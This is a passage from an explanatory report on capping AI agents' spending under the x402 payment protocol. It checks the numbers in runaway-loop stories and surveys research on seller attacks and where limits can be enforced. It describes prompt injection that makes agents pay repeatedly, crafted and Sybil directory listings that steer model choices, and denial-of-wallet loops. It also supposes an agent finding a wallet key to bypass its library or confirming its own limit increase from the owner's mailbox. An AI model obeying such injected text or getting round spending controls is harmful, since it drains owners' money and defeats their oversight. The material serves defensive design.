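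The retellings also disagree about what happened. PolicyLayer dates the loop to 2024, while ZenML and RapidFlow Automation date it to 2025. According to 1bcMax, monitoring was in place but only reported the costs, whereas ZenML lists the lack of real-time cost monitoring among the causes. RapidFlow Automation writes that the team mistook the rising bills for user growth, but Okodi writes in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* that nobody on the team knew until the bill arrived.

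Retellings have added details to the story. Anhaia points out that the four agents' roles (research, analysis, verification and summary) appear in the Tech Startups article but not in the original. Anhaia's own version quotes, without giving a source, a request to clarify "section 3.2" that one agent supposedly kept sending.

None of these retellings adds an invoice, a log or a statement from the model provider, so the story rests on one account, which also advertises a remedy. A loop of this kind is plausible, and ZenML considers the technical problems consistent with known ones, but nobody has independently confirmed the amount.

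Even if the $47,000 figure is right, the money went on API bills that the team apparently paid in arrears. PolicyLayer argues that x402 would have made the same loss immediate and irreversible, but a $500 wallet that nobody refilled would have stopped the loop at $500.

### Drain stories from companies that sell controls

xpay's *The Three Problems Every x402 Developer Faces (And How to Solve Them)* (2025), a post by a company that sells a spending firewall for agents, tells of a developer who puts $500 in an agent's wallet on a Friday afternoon. A seller returns status 429, which means that the client has sent too many requests. The agent retries in a loop at 100 calls a minute and, as in the weekend example, spends $300 an hour. xpay doesn't explain why the seller charges for requests that it turns away.

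According to xpay, the $500 wallet lasts 6.5 hours, but at $300 an hour it would be empty in one hour and forty minutes. For the money to last 6.5 hours, the agent would have to make only about 25 calls a minute. The story also appears under the heading "The $2,400 Loop Story", although a $500 wallet cannot lose $2,400 unless someone refills it. The story illustrates how a loop starts, but its numbers can't be used to estimate how fast a real one spends money.

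The same post opens with a quotation from an anonymous developer whose agent supposedly spent $8,400 over a weekend by calling one API in an endless loop. xpay dates the quotation to October 2024, seven months before x402 launched, though the year may be a mistake for 2025. A real x402 loop would have left a public record of transfers on the blockchain, but the quotation includes no wallet address to look up.

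PolicyLayer's *The Anatomy of a Wallet Drain* describes a hypothetical event, despite its subtitle, "How One Logic Loop Cost $100k". A trading agent with $100,000 is instructed to buy one unit of the cryptocurrency ether whenever the price falls below $3,000. The code neither pauses between checks nor records that the agent has already bought, so the agent buys 33 units in ten seconds. A per-transaction cap of one unit would allow every purchase.

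The $100,000 figure overstates the loss, because the owner still has the ether. PolicyLayer estimates the actual costs at about $5,000 from pushing up the market price and about $500 in network fees. Each trade is also about $3,000, far larger than a micropayment, but the fault would work the same way at five cents if an agent bought data each time it found a condition still true.

Khan's catalogue, the $47,000 story and these vendors' posts contain no documented case of an accidental loop that paid through x402 or a similar system. xpay's anonymous quotation comes closest. 1bcMax describes a loop that made real USDC payments, but it was a deliberate test of a wallet with a daily limit. The software sent requests as fast as it could until the wallet stopped signing. 1bcMax reports that spending stopped exactly at the limit but does not give the amount or the number of payments.

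## How dishonest sellers and injected instructions collect many small sums

In the payment loops above, the money mostly went to sellers that had done nothing wrong. A dishonest seller can try to produce the same pattern on purpose. The agent signs every payment itself, at a price within the owner's cap, so the seller doesn't have to steal a key or forge a signature.

The simplest method is to sell something worthless. For example, an agent pays five cents for a company report and gets a plausible but invented one. The agent may not notice, since it bought the report to get facts it didn't have. A seller can also take the money and return an error, and an agent with a careless retry rule will pay again.

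A seller can charge the common cap of ten cents for an answer that others sell for one cent. It can also split a $2 service, which the cap would block, into 40 calls at five cents each. Honest sellers also divide data into pages, so a large number of calls doesn't prove bad intent.

The seller can also add a line to each answer telling the agent that the result is incomplete and that it should request the next part. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because language models read data and instructions in the same stream of text and sometimes follow instructions in the data. Text planted on an unrelated web page can also send the agent to the seller in the first place.

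### Getting chosen as the seller

An agent that needs a service can search a directory such as Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services. Li, Wang and Wang tested how easily a seller could influence the agent's choice in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026). They built an imitation of the directory from a public list of x402 services. For each query, the search compared its words with each listing's name, description and tags, used a trust score to break ties, and returned the top ten. A language model then picked one. They ran 15 queries in each of 12 categories, with three models.

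In one experiment, researchers added a single listing per category, with a name and description written to appeal to the model. MiniMax-M2.7 chose the added listing in 71.8% of decisions, GPT-5.3 in 69.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 68.8%. Because these rates are so similar, the weakness probably lies more in how the directory presents sellers than in any one model.

In another experiment, one seller posed as several, which is called a Sybil attack, using fake listings with separate web domains and realistic descriptions. The models chose a lone fake 27.5% of the time on average. With five fakes in the category, they chose one of the five 60.2% of the time. Much of this effect may come from the fakes filling places on the shortlist, because if all five made a shortlist of ten, a random pick would land on a fake half the time. This doesn't explain the result for the lone fake, which a random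 pick from ten would choose only 10% of the time.

Fakes won much less often where they faced more competition. Five fakes won 93.3% of choices in document generation but 13% to 20%, depending on the model, in the crowded cryptocurrency category.

Li and colleagues counted the models' choices in this test, and no money changed hands. Each decision appears to have been independent, so the models could not avoid a seller based on earlier bad results. Still, the attack costs almost nothing to try, because a listing requires only a web address and some hosting.

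### Payments taken without service

Li and colleagues also showed that a buyer can make a valid payment and get nothing. The USDC contract accepts a signed authorization no matter who submits it, so an outsider who sees the authorization on its way to the seller can submit it before the facilitator does. The researchers did this to their own payment at a live service on Base Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no value. The transfer went through, but the seller's later attempt to settle failed because the nonce was already used, and the server returned another 402 response.

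An outsider has little to gain from this. The signature fixes the recipient, so the money still goes to the seller, and the outsider pays a network fee of about a cent. A dishonest seller, however, could collect the payment, claim that it failed, and ask for another. The buyer's software would receive a second 402, just as it does in the honest case described earlier, when confirmation is slow. Li and colleagues left fully malicious sellers out of their study, so they did not measure how often an agent would pay twice.

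Authorizations that cover a series of payments carry a different risk for the payer. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the broad form of "upto" that thirdweb offers. An outsider who copies a $1 authorization can use it for up to 99 more one-cent calls, all charged to the payer. The attack worked in all ten trials, but the payer cannot lose more than the signed maximum of $1.

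### Attacks that cost the seller

Most of the flaws described in the two papers let a buyer get service without paying, so they don't add to the losses of an honest agent's owner.

Some attacks exploit sellers that keep no record of which payments they have already accepted. Li and colleagues simultaneously sent 1,000 copies of one $0.001 payment to a live test service. The service delivered 248 times but collected only one payment, giving away about 25 cents' worth of answers. Ling and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 copies at a time, using their own shop and Coinbase's facilitator. The shop delivered twice for one payment in 6% of rounds.

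A web cache, which stores copies of pages to save work, can also send paid answers to clients that haven't paid. In a local test by Li and colleagues, a common cache program served a stored answer to all 1,000 nonpaying clients. The program stopped doing this when the seller marked the answer as private.

Sellers that deliver before a payment is final can lose the payment. Li and colleagues simulated a blockchain that sometimes drops recent transactions, and up to 5.18% of deliveries went unpaid. That figure assumes a 5% chance of a dropped transaction, and they saw no dropped transactions on the real test network.

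Services priced by usage can also go unpaid if they deliver the answer before they collect the final charge. Ling and colleagues set up a language-model service with thirdweb's software and sent it 50 requests at once, all relying on the same one-cent allowance. Each request passed the check because none of the others had settled yet. The service delivered answers worth 4.7 cents and collected about a tenth of a cent. In another burst, the service answered all 50 requests, but the facilitator's default limit on settlements let only five charges through.

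They also found that a payment for one item unlocked another at the same price in all 100 trials. The signature doesn't cover the web address, so a seller has to check separately what the buyer paid for. The seller still receives the full price, but a buyer can get around stock limits or access rules.

### Who pays for hidden computation

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer. A seller reselling such a model pays the provider for this reasoning, but the buyer sees only the answer. If the seller bases its price on the answer alone, it can end up charging the same for an easy question and a hard one, even though the hard one costs it far more.

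Ling and colleagues proved that no price of this kind can be fair to honest buyers and also protect the seller. Take one visible answer. Let C_min be the least it could cost the seller, C_max the most, and P the price. An honest buyer with the cheapest request pays P/C_min times what it cost. A buyer who deliberately triggers the most hidden reasoning causes costs of C_max/P times the price. Multiplying the two ratios gives

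(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min

The price P cancels out when the two ratios are multiplied, so any change in P that shrinks one ratio enlarges the other by the same factor. If the model can produce up to Θ hidden tokens for each visible one, and both kinds cost the same, then C_max/C_min is at least 1 + Θ. The best compromise is to set P at √(C_min × C_max), but both ratios are still at least √(1 + Θ).

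Suppose an answer costs the seller one cent without hidden reasoning and 16 cents with the maximum, so that Θ is 15.

| Price | Honest buyer pays | Seller loses on the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | The cost | $0.15 |
| $0.04 | 4 times the cost | $0.12 |
| $0.16 | 16 times the cost | Nothing |

The seller therefore bears the loss if the price is low, and honest buyers bear it if the price is high. The attacker gets cheap computation but no cash.

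Ling and colleagues project that a manipulative buyer could raise a seller's costs by a factor of 35 to 3,213, depending on the model. They took the ratios of hidden to visible tokens from published research and providers' documentation, and they measured visible tokens on only five of the ten models. Much of the range also comes from prompts that lengthen the visible answer, and a seller that charges per visible token would be paid for that extra length. For such a seller, the paper's ratios imply a factor of about 2 to 15.

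The larger factors apply to sellers that charge a flat price per call, which is the usual arrangement. In a June 2026 survey of Coinbase's directory, the researchers found up to 2,835 services that do variable amounts of computation. Nearly all charged a fixed price, with a median of one cent.

A seller could avoid the dilemma by also billing for the hidden tokens, but then the buyer has to trust the seller's count. Ling and colleagues treat inflated counts as a separate threat and cite CoIn, an auditing method that detects 94.7% of them. Under "upto", a dishonest seller could report ten cents of usage when the buyer used only four. The signed maximum limits the buyer's loss on each request, but an extra six cents looks like ordinary variation and could recur on every call.

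### Text that runs up the bill

An attacker can also make an agent waste money without receiving any of it, which is called a denial-of-wallet attack. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack in agents that use outside tools. In its scenario, a tool that the owner has already approved returns long, plausible text that encourages the agent to call it again. The resulting language model charges go to the model's provider.

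The cost rises quickly because a model needs the earlier conversation to continue a task. The provider bills for that text again at each call. If the first prompt has A tokens and each tool result adds T tokens, the model reads a total of

N × A + N(N − 1)/2 × T

tokens over N calls. With results of 1,000 tokens, the tool's text alone accounts for 190,000 tokens after 20 calls and 780,000 after 40. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples this part of the bill.

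Zhang and colleagues tested six versions of the attack on six families of models, in 243 sessions that included ordinary tasks for comparison. Some versions kept the tool's results at a steady size, while others varied the format, spread the calls over several tools, or started small and grew. One prompted the model for long answers, and one adjusted its size depending on whether the agent kept going.

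In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio overstates the expense because the sessions began with requests of only a few words. Of the 69 attack sessions that the researchers could price, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025.

Shortening the history lowers costs. In a separate experiment with two providers, keeping the tools' full text cost 21% to 36% more on average than deleting or summarizing it. With deletion, only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results succeeded on each provider. With summaries, 10 of 12 succeeded on one provider and 11 on the other.

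In an x402 version of this attack, the tool's operator could charge for each call. A session of 20 calls at five cents each would bring in a dollar, on top of the model charges. Summaries would not reduce the fees, which depend on the number of calls. Zhang and colleagues did not test paid tools.

### Which of these defenses bound the total

Zhang and colleagues propose four controls that the agent's own software applies before each new call to the model. The amounts below are their middle settings.

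| Control | Middle setting | Does it bound total spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 50,000 per session, 20,000 per turn | Indirectly, through the price per token |
| Growth alarm | Triggers when the prompt grows unusually fast | No |
| Call limit | 15 tool calls per session, with tighter limits on bursts and long runs | Yes, if each call has a maximum price |
| Spending limit | $0.10 per session | Yes, apart from the last call |

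Spending can exceed the spending limit because the limit responds only to charges the agent has already incurred. One replayed attack reached $0.128 before the controls stopped it. For x402 payments, the call limit may be just as useful, because 15 calls capped at ten cents each cost at most $1.50. The growth alarm would probably miss a paid loop if the answers were short, since the prompt would hardly grow.

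Together, the controls stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of three settings. These were replays, so the attacker could not respond to the controls. The researchers also built seven sequences designed to stay close to the limits, and the controls stopped those too. Each limit applies to a single session, so an attacker who reaches the same owner's agents in 1,000 sessions could still cost that owner about $100.

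Tight limits also stop useful work. In a test of 24 long tasks, 13 succeeded with a fixed limit of $0.10, and 22 succeeded when up to $0.16 was released as the agent passed verified milestones. The second setup also allowed more spending, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking progress.

### What it takes to earn $10,000

At five cents a payment, a seller needs 200,000 payments to take in $10,000. If all the payments fell in one month, settling them through Coinbase's facilitator would cost the seller $199, or about 2% of the total. How hard the money is to collect in practice depends on how many wallets it comes from.

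| Wallets | Payments from each | Loss per wallet | Time needed at 100 payments a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | $10,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| 100 | 2,000 | $100 | 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 200 | $10 | 2 minutes |
| 10,000 | 20 | $1 | 12 seconds |

To take the full amount from one wallet, the attacker has to find an owner whose agent can access $10,000 with no working limit on total spending, and then go unnoticed for more than a day.

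If an attacker takes one dollar from each of 10,000 wallets, a limit of $2 an hour would allow every payment, and so would Circle's default limit of 100 USDC a month. Few people would spend ten minutes investigating a missing dollar. An aggregate limit can therefore protect each owner well without reducing the attacker's total income.

The attacker then has to find enough customers. If a crafted listing wins 70% of choices, as in the test by Li and colleagues, about 14,300 agents must search for that kind of service before 10,000 choose the attacker. In the cryptocurrency category, even five fake listings would need 50,000 to 75,000 searching agents. Each agent that chooses the attacker must also make 20 payments before it stops buying. Charging ten cents instead of five would halve the number of customers needed, as long as the higher price didn't deter them.

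Denial of wallet is much less attractive to an attacker who wants money, because it earns the attacker nothing. The attack sessions priced by Zhang and colleagues cost the victim an average of $0.82 each, so it would take about 12,200 of them to inflict $10,000 in losses.

### Reputation and lists of approved sellers

A reputation system can make the scheme unprofitable if it removes dishonest sellers before they recover their setup costs. Suppose a directory drops a listing after 100 complaints, each victim loses $1, and every victim complains. The listing earns $100 before it is removed. If a new web domain costs $10, the attacker clears $90 and starts again under another name, and 100 such listings take $10,000 from victims. A $150 deposit that the seller forfeits on removal would turn each listing into a loss.

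But if only one victim in 50 complains, the listing stays up until it has taken in $5,000, and the deposit no longer deters anyone. Complaints may well be that rare when the loss is a dollar and the customer is a program that didn't detect anything wrong.

Good reputations are also cheap to fake if they depend on sales. A seller can use its own wallets to buy from itself and get the money back. At Coinbase's prices, 10,000 fake sales in a month would cost $9 in settlement fees. Li and colleagues recommend giving weight to reputation, making fake registrations harder, and limiting how much of a shortlist one provider can fill, but they tested none of these measures. Ling and colleagues consider reputation for buyers and warn that it brings back the problem of fake identities.

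A list of approved sellers is a stronger barrier. A new listing earns nothing from an agent that pays only approved addresses, however attractive its description. The agent's software can check the recipient's address against the list before signing a payment, because the address is one of the signed fields.

Approved sellers can still cheat, and so can attackers who take over their servers. The list of approved sellers in Ghosh's slow-drain test didn't guard against either, and every attack by Zhang and colleagues came from a tool the owner had already approved. Such a list also prevents an agent from buying from a service it discovers halfway through a task, although allowing those purchases was one of Coinbase's main arguments for x402.

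The entries on the list also need to be narrow. In an April 2026 directory snapshot by Li and colleagues, one web domain accounted for 77.5% of 13,760 listings. An owner who approved that whole domain would let the agent pay more than 10,000 services.

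## Where a limit on total spending can be enforced

To limit an agent's total spending, software has to keep a running total and refuse the next payment before the seller can collect it. A developer can put that software in several places between the agent and its money. The further it is from the language model, the harder it is for a faulty or manipulated agent to get around, but the less information it has about what a payment is for.

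### In the prompt and the client library

A developer can write the limit into the agent's instructions, for example "spend no more than $5 on this task". The language model has more information about the task than any other part of the system, so it can assess whether a company report is worth five cents. But it may miscount its spending, or text planted on a web page may cause it to ignore the limit, and then nothing else in the system stops the agent from overspending.

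In *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a post reproduced by HKU SPACE AI Hub, Amazon Web Services engineers Smith and Bachar argue for enforcing the limit outside the model. They say a developer can't guarantee that a model won't mistake a seller's response for permission to spend, or pay twice because of an unexpected retry.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) also concludes that software other than the agent has to enforce the agent's budget, in this case a budget for access rights. Earlier schemes gave such budgets to human employees, who had a reason to save them because heavy users could expect an audit. An agent does not fear an audit. The paper still proposes showing the agent how much of the budget each option would use. That seems sensible for payments too, since an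 agent that knows it has $3 left can look for a cheaper source.

The client library reads the seller's price and prepares the payment. It also has access to the recipient and the web address, and it can refuse to sign. Many libraries cap only single payments unless the developer adds a limit on the total. Any program that can read the wallet's private key can bypass the library. For example, an agent that can run commands on its own machine might find the key in a configuration file and sign with a different tool.

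Cloudflare offers a client of this kind in its Agents SDK. According to Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments*, the client wrapper handles 402 responses automatically, and a developer can add a step for a person to confirm the payment. The guide does not describe a cap on individual payments or on total spending.

### In a proxy

A proxy is a separate program that relays the agent's web requests. It can match each payment to the page the agent asked for, which the payment signature does not record, and it can keep one total for every agent that connects through it. An agent that holds its own key can bypass the proxy by contacting the seller directly, unless the network blocks every other route.

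A proxy doesn't necessarily track spending. AWS's proxy, AgentCore Gateway, checks which agent is calling which paid tool and with what parameters. According to the AWS post on HKU SPACE AI Hub, a different part of the system controls how much the agent may spend.

Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, put a spending policy directly in front of payment and measured the result. Their system imitates UPI, India's instant bank-payment network, and uses ordinary currency instead of stablecoins. It works as follows:

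1. The agent requests data and gets status 402 with a price and a reference number.
2. The agent sends both to a payment service.
3. The service refuses the payment if it is over $10, or if it would bring the day's accepted payments above $100.
4. Otherwise, the service records the payment and issues a signed pass, which works once and expires after 300 seconds.
5. The agent exchanges the pass for the data.

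If c₁, c₂, … are the payments the service has accepted that day and B is the daily budget, step 3 guarantees that

c₁ + c₂ + … ≤ B

no matter what the agent does, provided that every payment goes through the check.

The researchers ran six scenarios with and without the spending policy. Every request cost $10, and the figures below are for one run of each scenario.

| Scenario | Requests | Spent without policy | Spent with policy |
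|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 20 | $200 | $100 |
| Overspending | 15 | $150 | $100 |
| Reused passes | 10 | $100 | $100 |
| Forged passes | 10 | $0 | $0 |
| Passes used after a short wait | 5 | $50 | $50 |
| Repeated payment requests | 5 | $50 | $50 |
| Total | 65 | $550 | $400 |

Uddin and colleagues report this as a 27.3% reduction in spending. But $100 of the $150 saved came from normal use, where the service refused the last ten of 20 requests because the budget had run out. The percentage depends on how many requests the researchers chose to send. With 100 requests in a single scenario, the same policy would have cut spending by 90%, and with ten it would have saved nothing.

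The success rate for normal use was 50%. The 52.8% that the paper reports for legitimate requests is an average over all six scenarios, including the two that consist of attacks.

The check took almost no time. Requests in normal use were faster on average with the policy (87 milliseconds) than without it (107 milliseconds), because refused requests ended early.

In the experimental version, each request specifies the mode the service uses to handle it, and one mode turns the policy off. This made comparisons easy, but an agent could escape the budget by choosing that mode. A real service would have to set the mode itself. The experiment also ran on one machine with a simulated bank, so it provides little evidence of how well the limit on total spending holds when many payments arrive at once.

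### In the wallet or signing service

A signing service keeps the private key away from the agent. The agent requests a signature, and the service can refuse. The service sees the amount, token and recipient of everything the wallet signs, so it can track total spending even if the agent uses several client libraries. It usually can't determine whether a purchase was useful. An attacker has to change the service's rules or get the key to bypass it.

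Fireblocks puts all the limits in this service, and its paying agent has none of its own. A company can write rules that cap each payment, for example at 1 USDC, and total spending per hour or per day. The rules still apply if an attacker takes over the computer the agent runs on. Without any rules, a funded wallet pays whatever the seller asks. The agent checks the balance before it pays, but only to avoid signing a payment the wallet can't cover.

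Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes caps on each transaction and each session. In one of its wallets, a person sets both caps in the wallet's interface, and Coinbase says agents can't change them. Agents can use that wallet only to pay for x402 services, not to send money to arbitrary addresses. Coinbase's command-line wallet lets agents send and trade tokens, though Coinbase says its limits apply before any transaction.

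Since the agent can't raise the limit itself, the weak point is the procedure for raising it. Fireblocks recommends that two people approve every rule change. Circle confirms an increase with a one-time code, emailed to the address linked to the agent's session. This works well if only the owner reads the mailbox, but an agent with access to it could presumably confirm the increase itself. Cobo, another wallet company, fixes the limits when a spending agreement takes effect, so nobody can raise them during the agreement.

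FluxaPay offers a monthly limit per agent but treats a limit of zero as no limit. An owner who sets the limit to zero to stop a runaway agent would instead remove the last restriction on the agent.

### In a contract on the blockchain

The owner can also put the limit in a contract that the blockchain enforces. *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three ways to give an agent spending authority on a blockchain.

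| Who enforces the authority | How it works | Can it limit the total? |
|---|---|---|
| A contract that acts for the agent | The contract checks which functions the agent's role may call | Not through roles alone |
| The token's own contract | The owner approves an allowance, and the agent may draw up to that amount | Yes, for one token and one spender |
| A programmable wallet | The wallet is itself a contract and checks each operation against the owner's rules | Yes, if the rules include a running total |

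Roles alone don't limit the amount, because an agent whose role lets it call a payment function can call it 10,000 times. An allowance of $50 does limit the total, but it has no daily reset, so the owner has to approve more when it runs out. The allowance also protects the owner's money only if the agent doesn't have the wallet's key, since an agent with the key can sign a transfer itself.

Programmable wallets can have more detailed rules, such as a spending limit per hour or per day. Under ERC-4337, a standard for such wallets on Ethereum-style networks, the agent submits an operation, and the wallet's contract checks the signature and the rules before it goes through. However, an x402 payment may begin as a message signed outside the blockchain rather than as an operation submitted to the wallet. Ghosh's signing guard missed such messages for this reason, so a developer should test whether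 the wallet's running total includes them.

Zhang and colleagues also sort spending rules by what they can express. The simplest specify which actions an agent may take, stricter ones restrict the amount or recipient of a payment, and the most detailed take past behavior into account, including total spending. Later in the survey, they write that none of these rules captures cumulative spending, which contradicts their definition of the most detailed kind. The criticism is fair for the simpler rules and for a running total that covers only one of an agent's several identities.

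They also point out that an owner usually grants this authority in advance and revokes it only after something has gone wrong. Until then, a contract will keep accepting bad payments that satisfy its rules. Revocation therefore lets the owner stop the agent sooner once a problem is detected, but it does not speed up detection.

### In the payment platform

A payment platform manages the whole process for the developer, including the wallet connection, signing and records. AWS's platform, AgentCore payments, became generally available on 18 August 2026 (AWS, *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). It pays through wallets from Coinbase or Privy, which Stripe owns. The user puts money in the wallet, then separately gives the agent permission to spend it, and can revoke that permission.

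Each payment belongs to a session with an expiry time and, optionally, a budget. The example session in AWS's *Create a payment session* has a $100 budget and lasts 60 minutes. Before signing a payment, the platform checks the remaining budget and refuses the payment if it would exceed that amount. If signing fails, the platform returns the amount to the budget.

AWS's *CreatePaymentSession* makes the budget optional but requires an expiry time between 15 minutes and eight hours. At the weekend example's rate of $300 an hour, a session with no budget could cost $2,400 before it expired. The only spending limit in AWS's *SessionLimits* is the session total, whereas the client libraries cap each payment but not the total. A seller that asks for $100 could take the entire session budget in one payment, so it makes sense to set a per-transaction cap in the client as well.

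A session budget also doesn't limit spending across sessions. Suppose the developer's code opens a new session with a $100 budget every hour. The runaway agent spends each budget in 20 minutes, for a total of $6,400 over the 64-hour weekend. If the code opens a new session as soon as the old budget runs out, the agent spends the full $19,200, as it would have without any budgets.

AWS separates the permission to set up sessions from the permission to pay. According to the AWS post on HKU SPACE AI Hub, no single role can both raise a budget and spend from it. This protects the owner only if the agent can't use the setup role, either directly or through a program that opens sessions on request. AWS's command-line tool has an option that automatically creates or reuses a session with a default limit. This is convenient, but it means no person decides whether to open a new session.

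### In the prefunded balance

The last limit is the money in the wallet. It needs no counter, because each payment reduces the balance and the blockchain rejects a transfer the wallet can't cover. It also limits the loss if a thief gets the private key, when a rule in the signing service would no longer help. But it blocks good and bad purchases alike, and only once the money has run out.

A wallet's balance no longer limits total spending once someone else's software can add to it. Fireblocks recommends keeping the balance small and topping it up on a schedule. Refilling the weekend agent's wallet to $500 every midnight works like a daily limit. The agent spends $500 on each of the four dates, or $2,000 in total, which is four times the loss without refills but about a tenth of the loss with unlimited automatic refills.

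### What current products offer

The table compares the limits on offer. A dash marks a limit or setting that the product's guide does not describe.

| Product | Per-transaction cap | Aggregate limit | Period | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase agent wallets | Yes | Yes | Session | — |
| AWS AgentCore payments | — | Yes | Session, up to 8 hours | Off |
| Fireblocks | Yes | Yes | Hour or day | Off until the owner writes rules |
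| Cloudflare Agents SDK | — | — | — | — |
| Stripe and Tempo's MPP sessions | — | The deposit | Until the channel closes | On, for each channel |
| Circle agent wallets | Yes | Yes | Day, week and month | On, at 100 USDC a month |
| FluxaPay | — | Yes | Calendar month | — |

Most of these companies sell a limit on total spending, so the technology exists. But only Circle's limit covers a whole wallet by default, since the MPP deposit covers a single channel.

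Even Circle's limit has gaps. It covers only USDC and the euro stablecoin EURC, and only money that moves through Circle's service. It also doesn't restrict which contracts the agent can call, so Circle recommends adding a list of approved contracts. But it treats token approvals cautiously, counting the full amount as soon as the agent submits one.

### Prepaid wallets and API keys billed afterward

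Companies that sell agent wallets often argue that a wallet with a hard limit is safer than an API key, the code a provider uses to identify a customer and bill it later. An agent with a $500 wallet has to stop at $500, while an agent with a key can keep running up charges until someone reads the bill, as in the $47,000 story, if it is true.

The direct evidence for the wallet is a vendor test by 1bcMax, in which a loop stopped at the wallet's daily limit. The test did not compare the wallet with an API key. Because the wallet's limit was turned on, the test also can't show what happens to owners who never set one.

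The argument fails if the wallet refills automatically, or if the limit is optional and nobody sets it. In either case, the runaway agent can spend $19,200 over the weekend, just as it could with a billed key. The wallet's money has also already been spent by Monday, whereas a customer with an unpaid bill can contact the provider before paying.

A billed service can have a hard limit too. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes an optional dollar budget for agents that run on the company's platform. The platform adds up the cost of the session's usage at public prices and stops sending new requests to the model when the total reaches the budget. A request already in progress still finishes, so the final cost can slightly exceed the budget. With a $500 budget on a single session, the agent would lose about as much as it would with a $500 wallet.

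A prepaid wallet limits spending by default, because the agent can't pay until someone decides how much to put in. With a billed key, the agent can often start spending before anyone has thought about a maximum. This is a good reason to prefer a small prepaid balance for an unattended agent.

An API key works with only one provider, so a manipulated agent can waste money there but can't send it to a stranger. A wallet can pay any seller that accepts its tokens, including one the attacker has just set up. So although a prepaid wallet makes the maximum loss smaller, it may well make an attack more profitable. Restricting the wallet to a list of approved sellers removes much of this difference.

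### What a hard total costs

A hard limit stops good payments along with bad ones. Suppose an agent needs 1,200 five-cent calls, or $60 in total, to finish a market report but has a limit of $50 a day. It stops after 1,000 calls, having spent $50 without finishing the report. If the data go out of date overnight, it has to start again the next day and will reach the limit at the same point.

Products differ in what they do when spending reaches the limit. AWS denies all further payments in the session. Anthropic pauses the session, preserving the agent's work, and resumes it when the owner raises or removes the budget. FluxaPay asks for a one-time approval of the next payment, so its limit is the point at which a person takes over. In their review of access budgets for employees, Parkinson and colleagues found schemes that sent the employee to a manager, sold the employee more budget, flagged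 the case for an audit, or punished the employee. Their own proposal sends the owner one combined request instead of many small ones.

An attacker can also use the limit to shut the agent down. If planted instructions send an agent with a $50 daily limit into a loop of 100 five-cent calls a minute at 00:01, it will reach the limit by 00:11 and be unable to buy anything for almost 24 hours. The attacker doesn't need to be the seller or receive any of the money. For a company whose agent buys the data it trades on, a day without data could cost far more than $50.

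A shorter period makes this attack harder to sustain, but it also blocks more legitimate bursts of spending. With a limit of $2 an hour, the attacker has to trigger 40 wasted calls every hour to keep the agent idle, and each burst is another chance for someone to notice.

Sharing a limit among customers makes the attack easier. If 20 customers use an agent with a single $50 daily limit, one hostile customer can spend it all and block the other 19. The company could split the $50 into separate allowances of $2.50 per customer. No customer could then block another, but someone who needed $4 of data would be refused even on a day when the others spent nothing. With allowances of $5 and the overall limit still at $50, that customer could buy the data, and it would take ten hostile customers to block everyone else.

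## Keeping one total across parallel payments, sub-agents and wallets

A limit on total spending can fail even when every check against it is correct. Suppose an agent runs as two processes that share a budget with $10 left. Each process reads the balance at the same moment, confirms that it covers a $6 purchase, and pays, so the agent spends $12. Programmers call this a race because the outcome depends on timing. If one process had recorded its payment before the other read the balance, the second would have found only $4 and stopped.

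The counter can also end up wrong. If two processes each read $10, subtract $6 and write back the result, the counter shows $4 left, although the agent is $2 over budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar fault in two disconnected copies of a budget. Each copy shows one unit left, and an agent spends it on each side. When the copies merge, the balance is zero, the same as after a single payment.

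How far workers can overspend a shared limit depends on the fault in the software. Suppose 20 workers share a $50 limit and each makes one five-cent payment at a time. If the counter adds every payment correctly but a moment late, the workers can exceed the limit by at most 95 cents, because up to 19 other payments can be missing from the counter when the last one passes the check. If the workers overwrite one another's updates, the counter may record only one payment in 20, allowing them to spend $1,000 before it reaches $50.

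### One ledger or fixed shares

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. Suppose the budget is a whole number of dollars and none of it has been spent. One payment of half the budget, rounded down, plus $1 is within the limit, but two exceed it. With a $10 budget, these are the two $6 purchases above. More careful checking by each agent doesn't help, because neither agent's records contain the total.

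Heng gives two remedies. The owner can keep one ledger that checks the total before any payment goes through, or split the budget into fixed shares that add up to B, so that each agent only has to check its own share. The ledger would have allowed only one of the $6 purchases. With shares of $5 each, each agent would have had to refuse its purchase, even if the other spent nothing.

Heng tested both remedies on TeamBench, a set of tasks for teams of AI agents. A planner, an executor and a verifier, all using the same language model, shared a budget of 20 command runs. Without enforcement, the team went over budget in all five runs, issuing 57 to 72 commands. Showing the agents a live count cut the median number of commands from 70 to 29, but four of five runs still went over. When the software refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20. Fixed shares of 14 commands for the executor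 and six for the verifier also prevented every overrun.

The teams with fixed shares got further with the task than the teams with the ledger, but the ledger runs included an extra approval check, so the comparison is weak evidence of which remedy is better. The test covered one task and counted commands, not money. Telling agents the total did not make them keep to it, but the reported counts don't show how often an agent acted on an outdated number and how often it ignored a correct one.

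### Reserving the money before signing

A ledger that adds up only settled payments is still open to a race. An x402 payment on Base takes about a second to settle, and during that second the money looks available to every other process. The ledger therefore has to set the money aside before the agent signs:

1. The client asks the ledger to reserve the most that the payment could cost.
2. The ledger adds this amount to all settled payments and existing reservations. If the sum is within the limit, the ledger records the reservation in the same step, so no other request can come between the check and the record. Otherwise it refuses.
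3. The client signs a payment authorization for no more than the reserved amount, saves its nonce and expiry time, and sends it.
4. When the payment settles, the ledger moves the amount actually paid from "reserved" to "settled" and releases the remainder.
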